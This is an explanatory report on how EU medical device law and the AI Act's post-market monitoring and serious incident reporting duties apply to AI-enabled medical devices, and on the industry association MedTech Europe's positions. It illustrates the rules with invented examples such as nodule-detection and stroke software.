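# MedTech Europe on post-market monitoring and serious incident reporting under the AI Act and EU medical device law

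## MedTech Europe and the two sets of rules for AI devices in use

MedTech Europe is the trade association of Europe's medical technology industry, whose products range from bandages and blood tests to pacemakers. Some of these products now contain artificial intelligence, such as software that looks for signs of disease on a scan. Two sets of EU rules govern what the makers of such products must do once the products are in use. Medical device law requires them to monitor how a device performs and report serious incidents to the authorities. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73.

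EU device law consists of two regulations. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Devices Regulation or MDR, covers products such as implants, scanners and software that interprets scans. Regulation (EU) 2017/746, the IVDR, covers in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood or tissue.

MedTech Europe has more than 140 multinational companies and more than 45 medical technology associations as members, and smaller firms can join as research partners. The European industry as a whole has more than 36,000 companies, 90% of them small or medium-sized, and employs more than 950,000 people. *The European Medical Technology in Figures* (2026) bases these industry totals on MedTech Europe's yearly survey of national associations. The totals include Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, so they are higher than they would be for the EU alone.

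In an undated *Declaration of membership in other organisations/networks*, MedTech Europe lists itself as a stakeholder in around ten working groups of the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG). The MDCG is an expert group of representatives of the national authorities, chaired by the European Commission, that issues non-binding guidance on device law.

Only some MedTech Europe members make products covered by the AI Act. A member that sells scan-reading software is a "manufacturer" under device law and usually a "provider" under the AI Act. Both terms refer to the company responsible for the product, and MDCG (2025) equates them in a set of questions and answers that it endorsed jointly with the Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member state representatives under the AI Act. The terms for the people who use the product match less closely. A hospital that uses the software is a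 "deployer", the AI Act's term for anyone who uses an AI system professionally. Under device law, a "user" can also be a layperson, so a patient who operates a device at home is a user but not a deployer.

The guidance also gives the official reason for having both regimes, which it treats as complementary. Device law deals with the risks of medical software but does not explicitly address risks specific to AI, and the AI Act fills that gap with requirements on health, safety and fundamental rights. MedTech Europe disagrees, and in a joint statement with five other organisations in October 2026 it warned of "two parallel product-regulatory systems with overlapping and divergent requirements".

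### When a device is a high-risk AI system

Articles 72 and 73 concern high-risk AI systems, the most strictly regulated systems that the AI Act permits. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if that device needs an assessment by a notified body. Notified bodies are independent organisations that certify devices before sale and audit manufacturers afterwards.

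In practice, the second condition usually decides whether an AI device is high-risk, and it depends on the device's risk class under device law. The MDR ranks devices from Class I, the lowest, through IIa and IIb to III, and the IVDR ranks tests from A to D. According to the MDCG guidance, AI devices in Class IIa and above qualify as high-risk, as do tests in Class B and above. Most Class I devices do not, because their manufacturers can sell them without a notified body. The exceptions are devices that are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments.

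Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that finds suspicious nodules on chest scans. Because doctors rely on its output for diagnosis, the program is in Class IIa or higher and is therefore a high-risk AI system. An app that uses machine learning to predict fertile days for someone hoping to conceive would ordinarily be a Class I device, so it would not be high-risk.

Devices that a hospital makes and uses in-house under the exemption in Article 5(5) of the two device regulations also fall outside the high-risk tier. A hospital could write its own nodule finder, with the same abilities and faults as the commercial one, and Article 6(1) would not make it high-risk. The test is whether a notified body has to be involved, which is only a rough guide to how much harm the AI could do.

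A device's class determines whether its AI is high-risk, but the high-risk label does not move the device into a higher class. Al-Faruque (2025) highlighted this point when reporting on the guidance in *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act*.

The first condition has changed since the MDCG published its guidance in June 2025. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI omnibus, narrowed the AI Act's definition of "safety component". AI that serves only non-safety aspects of convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This matters for AI inside larger machines, such as scanners. A feature that tidies a scanner's image archive would probably fall outside the definition, while one that sets the radiation dose would stay within it. The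 nodule finder is unaffected because it is a medical device in its own right.

### What device law requires after sale

Every manufacturer must run a post-market surveillance system to collect and analyse experience with a device throughout its life. A surveillance plan sets out how the manufacturer will do this. Except for custom-made devices, the plan is part of the technical documentation, the file the manufacturer uses to show that its device meets the legal requirements.

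The IVDR's *Section 1 Post-market surveillance* also requires manufacturers to use the data to update their assessment of benefits and risks, revise the instructions for use and the performance evaluation, and identify any need for corrective action. The MDR has a matching list. A manufacturer that finds corrective action is needed must take it and inform the authorities and, where applicable, the notified body.

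MedTech Europe's *Submission of Vigilance Reports to Notified Bodies under EU MDR & IVDR* (2025) describes the main kinds of report that this work produces. Makers of higher-class devices write periodic safety update reports, which summarise the surveillance data and contribute to the device's benefit-risk profile. Trend reports cover statistically significant increases in the frequency or severity of incidents that are not serious. Serious incident reports cover individual events, broadly those involving death, serious harm to health or a serious threat to public health.

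A rise in the nodule finder's false alarms might require a trend report if it led only to unnecessary repeat scans. A missed tumour that went untreated for months could require a serious incident report. Manufacturers must also report field safety corrective actions, the measures they take on devices already in use to prevent or reduce the risk of serious incidents. Under device law, reporting serious incidents and corrective actions is called vigilance.

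Vigilance mainly involves the manufacturer and the competent authority, which is the national regulator for devices. The manufacturer reports the incident to the authority and investigates the cause. The authority evaluates the report, if possible together with the manufacturer, and assesses the risk. It also monitors the manufacturer's investigation and can intervene in it.

Notified bodies have a smaller role, and its extent is disputed. Annex VII of the regulations requires them to have procedures for reviewing vigilance data to estimate its effect on existing certificates. Some conclude that they must examine every report a manufacturer submits. MedTech Europe argues that this duplicates the competent authority's work and that notified bodies should instead consider the data during their regular surveillance audits. The fee averaged €285 per report in its members' survey answers, and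 MedTech Europe estimates that a manufacturer can pay €600,000 or more a year.

The regulations make the competent authorities responsible for evaluating individual incidents, which supports the association's reading. But the phrase "review vigilance data" does not limit how many reports a notified body may look at, and the cost figures come from the companies that pay the fees. The complaint concerns medical devices of every kind, and MedTech Europe's paper on it makes no request about AI.

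EUDAMED, the EU's database for medical devices, is meant to hold this information in one place. Its purposes under Article 33 of the MDR include informing the public about devices and their certificates, making devices traceable, helping manufacturers meet their information duties and letting national authorities work from the same data. Once its vigilance module is officially functional, manufacturers will have to file their serious incident reports there, and notified bodies will be able to see the data relevant to their certificates.

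### What the AI Act adds

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. This post-market monitoring is meant to check that the system still complies with the Act's own requirements, for example on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Like device law, the article requires a written plan within the technical documentation.

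Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. For medical devices, providers need to report only the incidents in Article 3(49)(c), which are breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights (SpringLex, 2024). A missed tumour that involves no such breach therefore falls only under the device vigilance rules.

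Articles 72 and 73 apply to high-risk AI in medical devices because the MDR and the IVDR are in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists EU product laws in two sections. For high-risk AI in Section A products, the Act applies directly, alongside the product's own law. Section B covers sectors such as civil aviation, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. Those provisions do not include Articles 72 and 73, and the requirements for high-risk AI must apply through the sector's own rules.

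In the AI omnibus, for example, the European Union moved the machinery regulation from Section A to Section B and instructed the Commission to add health and safety requirements for AI to that regulation. These requirements must reflect Articles 72 and 73, among others, so machine builders will have similar duties, but under machinery law. The Commission has proposed the same move for the MDR and the IVDR. MedTech Europe supports the proposal, which is still being negotiated.

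Section A products received more limited relief. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product's own law can replace the AI Act's requirements because it offers equal or better protection. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 but not Articles 72 and 73, so the Commission cannot use it to remove the monitoring and reporting duties, however closely device law matches them.

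### When the AI duties start for devices

The AI Act was originally due to apply in full to AI-enabled devices from 2 August 2027. In *The medical technology industry’s views on simplification of EU digital legislation* (2025), MedTech Europe asked for a delay until 2 August 2029. It argued that technical standards were late, that too few notified bodies might be ready to certify AI devices, and that manufacturers were still adapting to the MDR and the IVDR.

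The adopted omnibus delays the core rules for high-risk AI in products listed in Annex I by one year, to 2 August 2028. The European Union's reasons were similar to those MedTech Europe had given for a delay, citing delays in developing standards and setting up national authorities.

It is less clear when Articles 72 and 73 apply. The omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, but the European Commission's *Article 73* page places incident reporting in Chapter IX, along with post-market monitoring. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives that date for the reporting duty. Someone who read only Article 73 could conclude that device makers have had to comply since then.

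The Article 73 duty probably does not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. It binds providers of high-risk AI systems, and Article 6(1), the rule that makes a device high-risk, is in the part of Chapter III that was postponed to that date. Until then, no device is legally high-risk. The treatment of machinery supports this reading, because the new machinery requirements, including the counterparts of Articles 72 and 73, must apply by the same date to align with the high-risk rules. However, the omnibus has no provision setting a start date for Articles 72 and 73 as they apply to medical devices, so the conclusion depends on reading several provisions together.

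Many devices will remain outside the AI Act's high-risk rules even after August 2028. A manufacturer that has lawfully placed at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the rules start can keep selling that model without new obligations under them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A nodule finder first sold in 2027 could still be on sale in 2031 with only device law governing its surveillance. Because a significant redesign would end the exemption, it may be short-lived for software that changes often. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design has changed. The omnibus does not define "public authorities", so companies that sell to public hospitals may not know whether they must meet this deadline.

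## Post-market monitoring: one plan or two

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to a device, its manufacturer needs a post-market surveillance plan under device law and a post-market monitoring plan under Article 72 of the AI Act. The manufacturer can combine the two, but the combined plan must still include the items the AI Act requires, even where device law has similar requirements. In 2022, MedTech Europe asked for something close to an exemption from those overlapping items.

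### What each law requires

Articles 83 to 86 of the MDR set out the post-market surveillance duty for devices. Article 83 requires the surveillance system to be proportionate to the device's risk class and appropriate for its type, and to gather data on the device's quality, performance and safety.

Article 84 of the MDR requires the plan, and Annex III lists the information it must cover:

- serious incidents and field safety corrective actions
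- non-serious incidents and undesirable side effects
- trend reports
- specialist literature, databases and registers
- complaints and feedback from users, distributors and importers
- public information about similar devices

The plan also needs methods for investigating complaints and tracing devices that need correction, according to a summary by Australia's device regulator, the TGA. It must either include a plan for post-market clinical follow-up, which means collecting further clinical data on a device already in use, or justify not having one. The results go into a surveillance report for Class I devices (Article 85) or a periodic safety update report for higher classes (Article 86).

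Fimea, the Finnish regulator, explains in *System and plan* that manufacturers must proactively collect information about their own devices and comparable ones, rather than only wait for complaints.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance* has the current text of Article 72, and much of it resembles Article 83. Both articles call for active and systematic collection of performance data. The definition of a monitoring system in Article 3(25), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), refers, like device law, to finding any need for corrective or preventive action.

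The main difference is that Article 72 of the AI Act requires the manufacturer to use monitoring data to check compliance with the Act's requirements. These cover risk management, data quality, documentation, event logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 72 does not require a periodic report like the one in Article 86 of the MDR.

Where relevant, the manufacturer must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. The MDCG guidance describes this as the major change to monitoring. Suppose a hospital installs AI that reconstructs chest scans from a lower dose of radiation. The new images might look clear to a radiologist but cause the nodule finder, which was trained on older images, to miss more small nodules. Each product could be working as its maker intended, and the problem would appear only when someone studied them together.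 The guidance extends the analysis to other devices and software, whereas Article 72 refers only to "other AI systems".

The guidance also points to deployers, such as hospitals, as a new source of information. The AI Act requires them to monitor how a high-risk system operates and, where relevant, inform its provider.

### One plan for the nodule finder

The table below illustrates what a combined plan for the nodule finder might contain. Neither law has a checklist for this kind of product, and some entries depend on how one interprets a general duty.

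| Item in the plan | Device law | Article 72 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Missed tumours that seriously harmed patients | Required | Required as evidence about accuracy |
| Complaints from radiologists and distributors | Required | Relevant if they concern the Act's requirements |
| Literature and public information on similar products | Required | Not mentioned |
| Clinical follow-up plan, or a reason for having none | Required | Not mentioned |
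| Detection rate and false alarms in routine use | Required as performance data | Required as evidence about accuracy |
| Detection rate by age, sex and ethnicity | Not listed, but relevant to performance in the intended patients | Needed to check for bias |
| Whether the software still records the required event logs | Not listed | Required |
| Whether radiologists can understand and overrule the output | Relevant if it affects safe use | Required as a check on human oversight |
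| Effects of other AI systems on the results | Relevant if they affect safety or performance | Required where relevant |

Much of the raw data would be the same for both plans. The manufacturer could collect detection rates once, use the overall figure to update its assessment of benefits and risks, and break the figure down by patient group to look for bias. Keeping the results in two separate plans would only add paperwork.

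The AI Act's clearest addition is the event log. High-risk systems must record events automatically, partly to support monitoring. The MDCG guidance links these logs to finding bias that the manufacturer missed before sale.

### What MedTech Europe asked for

MedTech Europe initially argued that devices did not need a new AI law. Its *Response to the inception impact assessment* (2020) commented on an early outline of the Commission's options, which had listed post-market surveillance among the areas of risk. The association replied that the MDR and the IVDR already had "specific and quite far reaching obligations" on surveillance. It supported leaving sectors with their own regulation out of the new law.

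MedTech Europe accepted that new AI legislation might be necessary if an assessment of the sector revealed a material risk that device law did not sufficiently address. Even then, it wanted lawmakers to close the gap within existing regulations as far as possible.

The Commission instead proposed an AI Act that covered devices. MedTech Europe's *Response to the open public consultation* (2021) called the new duties "thematically similar" to those in device law but different in detail. The association accepted that the Commission did not intend duplication, but worried that manufacturers might still end up with two certifications from two notified bodies and two sets of technical documentation. Since the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, two sets could also have meant two plans.

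MedTech Europe raised the issue of the monitoring plan itself in December 2022, after the member states had agreed their negotiating position in the Council. Article 61 of the draft then contained the monitoring rules and let the Commission set a template for the plan. MedTech Europe's *Reaction to the EU Council's General Approach on the AI Act* warned that this could force manufacturers to adopt a separate template that diverged from device surveillance. The warning is one sentence in a four-page paper that is mostly about other matters, such as certification, definitions and data.

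In the same paper, MedTech Europe made the much broader request that the AI Act's requirements be "deemed to be fulfilled" where device law or another listed product law already addressed them. The request covered the technical requirements, the obligations of providers, and the chapters on monitoring, incident reporting and enforcement.

The European Parliament's negotiating position had a similar rule for high-risk AI obligations. In Futurium's *Stakeholder joint statement on access to innovative healthcare* (2023), healthcare representatives, from manufacturers to patient groups, welcomed the Parliament's approach as a way to remove conflicting requirements.

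The final Act did not include a general rule of this kind. When the Parliament approved the text in March 2024, MedTech Europe's *Medical technology industry perspective on the final AI Act* (2024) acknowledged that manufacturers could integrate "testing and reporting processes", information and documentation into their existing procedures. It described many other principles as unclear, including how far compliance with device law would count as compliance with the AI Act. The "reporting processes" here are part of showing that a product complies, so the remark does not address the incident reporting rules in Article 73. The paper did not mention post-market monitoring.

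### How far Article 72(4) meets those requests

Article 72(4) applies to products under Section A of Annex I, including medical devices. If the manufacturer already has a monitoring system and plan under the law that governs the product, it may add the necessary AI elements to them. The combined system must achieve "an equivalent level of protection". Device law already requires manufacturers to have a surveillance system and plan, so this option should be open to makers of high-risk AI devices generally.

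This removes most of the danger that MedTech Europe described in 2022. However, Article 61(4) of the Commission's 2021 proposal had already provided for the AI elements to become part of the existing system and plan, as appropriate. The final version made integration optional and added the condition about equivalent protection.

The article does not define equivalent protection or specify who decides whether a plan achieves it. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that its existing accuracy checks are enough, and an authority could reasonably object that they do not cover bias.

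Under Article 72(4), integration changes where a manufacturer documents its monitoring, but the manufacturer must still evaluate the system against every relevant requirement of the AI Act. The 2022 request would have treated some of those requirements as already fulfilled. A manufacturer whose device surveillance already addressed accuracy would have had nothing further to do on accuracy, but it would still have had to check the event logs, because device law has no matching duty. Disputes would probably have been about what "addressed" meant, since a law can address a subject and still provide weaker protection than the AI Act.

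The omnibus contains a narrower version of the same idea. It gives the Commission a new power to let a product's own law replace some AI Act requirements. This roughly matches what MedTech Europe requested on technical requirements and provider obligations, but not on monitoring, because the power does not extend to Article 72.

In its guidance, the MDCG strongly encourages manufacturers to use the Act's general option to integrate documents and procedures. It confirms that they can add the AI monitoring elements to their device surveillance plan instead of writing a second plan, but insists that they comply fully with both sets of rules.

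### From a binding template to guidance

The original Article 72(3) required the Commission to adopt an implementing act, a binding form of EU legislation, by 2 February 2026. The act was to set out a template for the monitoring plan and a list of what the plan must include. MedTech Europe had been worried about this power.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed removing the implementing act. A Council of the EU summary described the change as offering more flexibility in post-market monitoring. The final text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), replaced the act with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. According to Recital 41, part of the law's explanatory introduction, the template is voluntary so that providers can tailor monitoring to their own organisation.

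The MDCG guidance predates this change, so its answer on monitoring still describes the binding template and the old deadline. Manufacturers should follow the amended Article 72 on this point.

After the amendment, Article 72(4) still describes manufacturers integrating the AI elements "using the template". Read literally, this would require manufacturers that combine their plans to use the template, but not those that keep a separate AI plan. That reading would penalise the option meant to reduce paperwork, and it conflicts with the recital. The recital probably shows what lawmakers intended, but recitals are not binding in the way articles are, so the Commission could usefully settle this in its guidance.

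Article 72 seems likely to apply to devices from 2 August 2028, which would give manufacturers eleven months between the deadline for the guidance and the start of the duty. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives the date as 2 August 2026, which would have required manufacturers to have an AI monitoring plan thirteen months before the guidance was due.

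### Whether the two duties duplicate each other

MedTech Europe has a good argument that they do. Device law already requires manufacturers to look actively for changes in performance, even when no patient has been harmed. For a nodule finder, performance largely means accuracy, so if the software starts missing more nodules, a competent surveillance system should detect it. On this view, the AI Act makes the manufacturer analyse the same data again to answer a slightly different legal question.

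Part of the MDCG guidance supports this view. Its answer on training and testing data says that data collected under device law, including data used for monitoring, should represent the intended patients. The guidance describes this as important for managing bias and "dataset drift", where the data a system receives in use gradually diverges from the data used to develop it. It also mentions identifying groups of patients for whom a model may perform worse over time.

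The reply is that a manufacturer can run an ordinary surveillance system and still miss bias or drift that has not yet hurt anyone. Suppose the nodule finder detected 94% of nodules in testing before sale. Hospitals then replace their scanners, and the new images make nodules harder for the software to find in patients with small bodies, most of them women. These patients have one in ten nodules. The detection rate falls to 74% for them and stays at 94% for everyone else, so the overall rate falls only to 92%.

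Radiologists spot the nodules that the software misses, so there are no serious incidents, and few radiologists complain. The manufacturer might look at the overall rate, decide that the benefits still outweigh the risks and take no action. MedTech Europe's 2020 answer about changing AI would not solve the problem either, because it relied on the duty to assess changes to a device, and here the software has not changed.

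Article 72 gives manufacturers a stronger reason to look at the figures for each group, because they must check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and the handling of bias. Recital 37 of the omnibus makes the same case in general terms, listing bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness as risks specific to AI and concluding that the Act complements product law without duplicating it.

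But Article 72 would not guarantee that the manufacturer found the problem. It does not mention patient groups, set a threshold for action or fix how often the manufacturer must check. Under either law, the manufacturer would also need the radiologist's finding or a later scan to learn that the software had missed a nodule, and the hospital usually holds that information. The event logs can show what the software did, but not whether it was right.

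The duplication argument is therefore strongest against separate plans and repeated data collection, which Article 72(4) lets manufacturers avoid. It is weaker against the extra analysis, which a careful manufacturer might do under device law anyway but a less careful one could more easily leave out.

The main documents in the dispute do not establish how much the extra analysis would add in practice. MedTech Europe's 2022 and 2024 papers give no figures on how often device surveillance detects bias or drift, and recital 37 cites no cases that surveillance missed. In 2020, MedTech Europe had said that a sector-specific assessment should come before any new AI rules for devices, but neither the two later papers nor the recital refers to one.

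## Serious incidents: what is reported, to whom and when

Device law and the AI Act both require manufacturers to report "serious incidents", but they define the term differently. For medical devices that use AI, lawmakers avoided most double reporting by leaving deaths and injuries to the vigilance system under device law and limiting the AI Act report to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. It is still unclear what such a breach would look like in a medical device.

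### The two definitions

Under Article 2(65) of the MDR, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead to one of these outcomes:

- the death of a patient, user or other person
- a serious deterioration in someone's health, whether temporary or permanent
- a serious public health threat, such as an imminent risk of death or serious illness that may need prompt action

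The underlying term "incident" is also broad, covering malfunctions, deteriorating performance, user errors caused by a device's ergonomics, inadequate information from the manufacturer and undesirable side effects. The IVDR has the same three outcomes, and its definition of "incident" includes harm from a medical decision based on a test result.

Article 3(49) of the AI Act covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

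- (a) a person's death or serious harm to their health
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure
- (c) a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

Near misses count under device law because of the words "might have led or might lead". Suppose stroke software misses a bleed in the brain, and a radiologist happens to reopen the scan just before the patient receives a drug that would have worsened the bleeding. Nobody is hurt, but the manufacturer probably has to report it. An error that the normal routine reliably catches is less likely to qualify, which is why the missed nodules in the earlier example did not count as serious incidents.

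The AI Act's definition requires that harm or a breach has actually occurred. The Commission's 2021 proposal included near misses, but the final text dropped them. Device law therefore requires more reports on patient safety than the AI Act would.

The two laws are closest on what counts as a serious injury. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) bases its list of serious harms to health on MDCG vigilance guidance. The list includes life-threatening illness, impairment of a body function and a longer hospital stay. Indirect harm counts too, for example when software misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis.

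Latham & Watkins' client alert *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes that kind of error as reportable under the AI Act, but the exception in Article 73(10) means that manufacturers of high-risk medical devices do not have to report it under the Act.

### Deadlines and recipients

Under both laws, the manufacturer must report immediately once it has established a link between its product and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For deaths, a suspected link is enough. The table gives the deadlines, counted from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident.

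| Event | Device law (MDR Article 87) | AI Act in general (Article 73) | AI Act for high-risk medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident with no shorter deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days, for fundamental-rights incidents only |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days | No report for the death itself |
| Unanticipated serious deterioration in health | 10 days | 15 days | No report for the injury itself |
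| Serious public health threat | 2 days | No separate category | No separate category |
| Serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption | No separate category | 2 days | No report |
| Widespread infringement | No separate category | 2 days | 2 days, if it is also a fundamental-rights incident |
| Recipient | Device authority where the incident occurred | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Authority chosen by the member state where the incident occurred |

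A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states. The European Commission confirms in its draft that the two-day deadline applies only if the event is also a serious incident.

Both laws let the manufacturer send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline. Under device law, a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway. Article 73 has no matching rule.

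After reporting, the manufacturer must investigate. Under either law, it must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the product in a way that could affect later work on the cause. In its draft on the AI Act, the Commission gives software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files as examples of such changes. Retraining a faulty model at once could destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

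Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine for breaching the AI Act's reporting duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### How Article 73(10) works

Article 73(10) applies to high-risk AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of them. A manufacturer can work through it as follows:

1. Check whether the incident led to any of the four outcomes in Article 3(49). If it did not, the AI Act requires no report.
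2. Set aside outcomes (a), (b) and (d). For devices, none of these requires an AI Act report.
3. Check whether the incident led to a breach of an EU obligation that protects fundamental rights. If it did, an AI Act report is due, even if the manufacturer has already filed a device report about the same event.
4. Send the report to the authority that the member state has chosen for this purpose.

Under Article 74(3) of the AI Act, the device regulator, which already receives vigilance reports, is the default market surveillance authority for AI in devices, but a member state can choose another. An authority that receives a fundamental-rights report must inform the national bodies that enforce those rights, such as equality bodies.

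The exception leaves a gap because device vigilance has no category for harm to property, the environment or infrastructure. If a fault in an AI-controlled laboratory analyser wrecked the machine, with no risk to anyone and no delay to patients' tests, the manufacturer would not have to report it under either law.

Infrastructure harm could leave a more serious gap. The Commission's draft treats the permanent loss of patient data as a sign that a disruption is irreversible. If a scanner's AI corrupted a hospital's entire image archive, device law would require the manufacturer to report it only when the loss might seriously harm someone's health. The hospital might have separate duties under cybersecurity or data protection law. In practice the gap is probably small, because damage on that scale in a hospital usually endangers patients, and device law covers near misses.

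The Commission's April 2021 proposal already contained this exception, so MedTech Europe did not obtain it by objecting to the proposal. Article 62(3) of that text limited reports about medical devices, and about the credit-scoring systems of regulated banks, to breaches of obligations protecting fundamental rights. The association's papers on the draft Act date from later in 2021 and from 2022.

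MedTech Europe's 2020 response came before the proposal, so it may have had some influence. But it asked the Commission to leave regulated sectors out of the new law altogether, a much broader request. The Commission treated banks similarly, which suggests it had a general policy of relying on existing reporting systems.

### What counts as a fundamental-rights incident

The other three outcomes in Article 3(49) all involve death or "serious" harm or disruption, but the wording on fundamental rights has no such threshold. Read literally, it could cover even minor breaches. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of undefined and vague terms in the definition.

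In its draft, the European Commission proposes a narrow reading under which only infringements that significantly interfere with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale" would be reportable. Otherwise, it argues, authorities could receive many reports that need no action. Its examples of reportable infringements are a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from some ethnic groups.

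None of these examples involves a medical device. The passage on devices restates Article 73(10), then has "For example" followed by a blank placeholder. The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* asked respondents to suggest incidents that would fit there. The MDCG guidance covers reporting only in general terms and does not mention Article 73(10).

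The Commission published the draft guidance on 26 September 2025 and accepted comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The draft came after the AI Act's 2 August 2025 deadline for the guidance. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

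### An example: software that misses strokes in women

In this invented example, hospitals in four member states use software that checks head scans for bleeding in the brain. The manufacturer first sold it in 2029, after the high-risk rules for devices began to apply.

A woman arrives at a hospital with signs of a stroke. The software finds no bleeding, so a doctor gives her a drug to dissolve a clot. In fact she has a bleed, which the drug makes worse, and she dies. The manufacturer learns of her death on 3 October and suspects that the software contributed. It must send a device report immediately, and by 13 October at the latest.

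The manufacturer does not have to report the death under the AI Act. There is also no sign yet of a fundamental-rights incident, because one missed bleed does not show that the software works less well for women.

The manufacturer then audits 600 confirmed bleeds, 300 in men and 300 in women. The software detected 285 of the bleeds in men (95%) but only 234 of those in women (78%). The manufacturer receives these results on 3 December.

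| Event | Device report | Manufacturer's AI Act report |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer learns of the first death, 3 October | By 13 October | None |
| Audit reveals the gap, 3 December | By 18 December, or 5 December if it is a serious public health threat | By 18 December if it is a fundamental-rights incident, or 5 December if it is also a widespread infringement |
| Audit reveals other deaths linked to the software, 3 December | By 13 December | None for the deaths themselves |
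| Manufacturer warns hospitals not to rely on the software | Before the warning, unless it is urgent | No separate report |

The audit result could therefore trigger both reports. The gap is probably a serious incident under device law because the software might cause more deaths. Under the AI Act, the manufacturer must also decide whether anyone has breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights.

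One such obligation could come from Directive 2004/113/EC, which prohibits sex discrimination in access to goods and services. It covers indirect discrimination, where a practice applies to everyone but puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without a good justification. Here the hospitals used the same software for all patients, and women received a less reliable check. The hospitals rather than the manufacturer might have breached the directive, but the AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes those that lead to a breach indirectly.

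The manufacturer might also have breached the AI Act. The MDCG guidance explains that manufacturers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to prevent and correct them.

Under the directive's recitals, differences in health care are not discrimination if they result from physical differences between men and women. The manufacturer could rely on this if the gap arose because bleeds in women were harder to see on a scan. Its defence would be much weaker if it had trained the software mainly on scans of men.

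The gap would probably meet the Commission's "large scale" test, because it affects women in four countries. But the draft sets no minimum number of patients, hospitals or countries.

### The hospital's duty to notify

Hospitals have their own reporting duty. Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. The European Commission's draft proposes that "immediately" mean within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

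This is stricter than device law, which requires member states to encourage health professionals and patients to report suspected serious incidents but leaves any obligation to report to national law. The stricter rule could improve vigilance, because manufacturers often depend on hospitals to learn that their software has missed something.

However, Article 26(5) does not repeat the exception for devices. Read on its own, it would require the hospital in the stroke case to tell the AI Act authority about the woman's death, although the manufacturer does not have to. Article 73(10) could be read as limiting everyone's notifications about devices, but Article 73 is mainly about providers.

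Under the literal reading, if the hospital could not reach the manufacturer, Article 73 would apply to the hospital instead, presumably with the exception for devices. Oddly, the hospital might then have to report less than if it had reached the manufacturer. The Commission's draft does not address this problem.

### MedTech Europe's position on Article 73

MedTech Europe's recent papers on digital law do not ask for changes to Article 73. The AI chapter of its August 2025 paper makes six requests, on matters such as timing, notified bodies and clinical testing. The AI chapter of its *Digital Omnibus Consultation* (March 2026) makes six recommendations on similar subjects. Both papers discuss incident reporting elsewhere, in connection with cybersecurity and, in the later paper, data breaches.

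In its March 2026 paper, MedTech Europe asked lawmakers to move devices to Section B of Annex I, which would mean that Article 73 no longer applied to them directly. But it justified the request by citing duplicated procedures and the limited capacity of notified bodies, and did not mention serious incident reports.

No response from MedTech Europe to the consultation on the draft guidance appears to be public. The association may still have sent one, since the European Commission promised only a summary of aggregated results and said it "may" publish individual contributions.

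### Whether to keep the separate report

Manufacturers will probably rarely have to file the AI Act report for medical devices, but they still have to prepare for it. They need to know which authority each member state has chosen and have staff who can recognise a possible breach of equality or privacy law. Vigilance teams usually have medical and engineering expertise, and may not be able to judge whether a difference in accuracy is unlawful.

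The deadline is also hard to apply. In the stroke case, the 15 days could start when the manufacturer sees the audit results or when its lawyers conclude that the gap is probably unlawful. Under the second reading, a manufacturer could postpone the deadline by delaying its legal advice. The final guidance could solve this by counting the 15 days from when the manufacturer has the facts, and by adopting device law's rule that doubtful cases must be reported.

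The best argument for keeping the report is that some discrimination causes no serious injury. Suppose software rates patients' pain after surgery and consistently underestimates it in Black patients. They receive weaker pain relief, but few suffer a serious deterioration in health. The manufacturer might reasonably conclude that it does not have to file a serious incident report under device law, although EU law prohibits racial discrimination in health care. Under the AI Act, an authority would hear about the problem and pass it to the bodies responsible for equality.

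A separate form is less important. The manufacturer could give the same facts in an extra section of the device report, provided that the report was also required when nobody had been seriously hurt and that the equality bodies still received it.

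## Calls for one reporting channel and one body of rules

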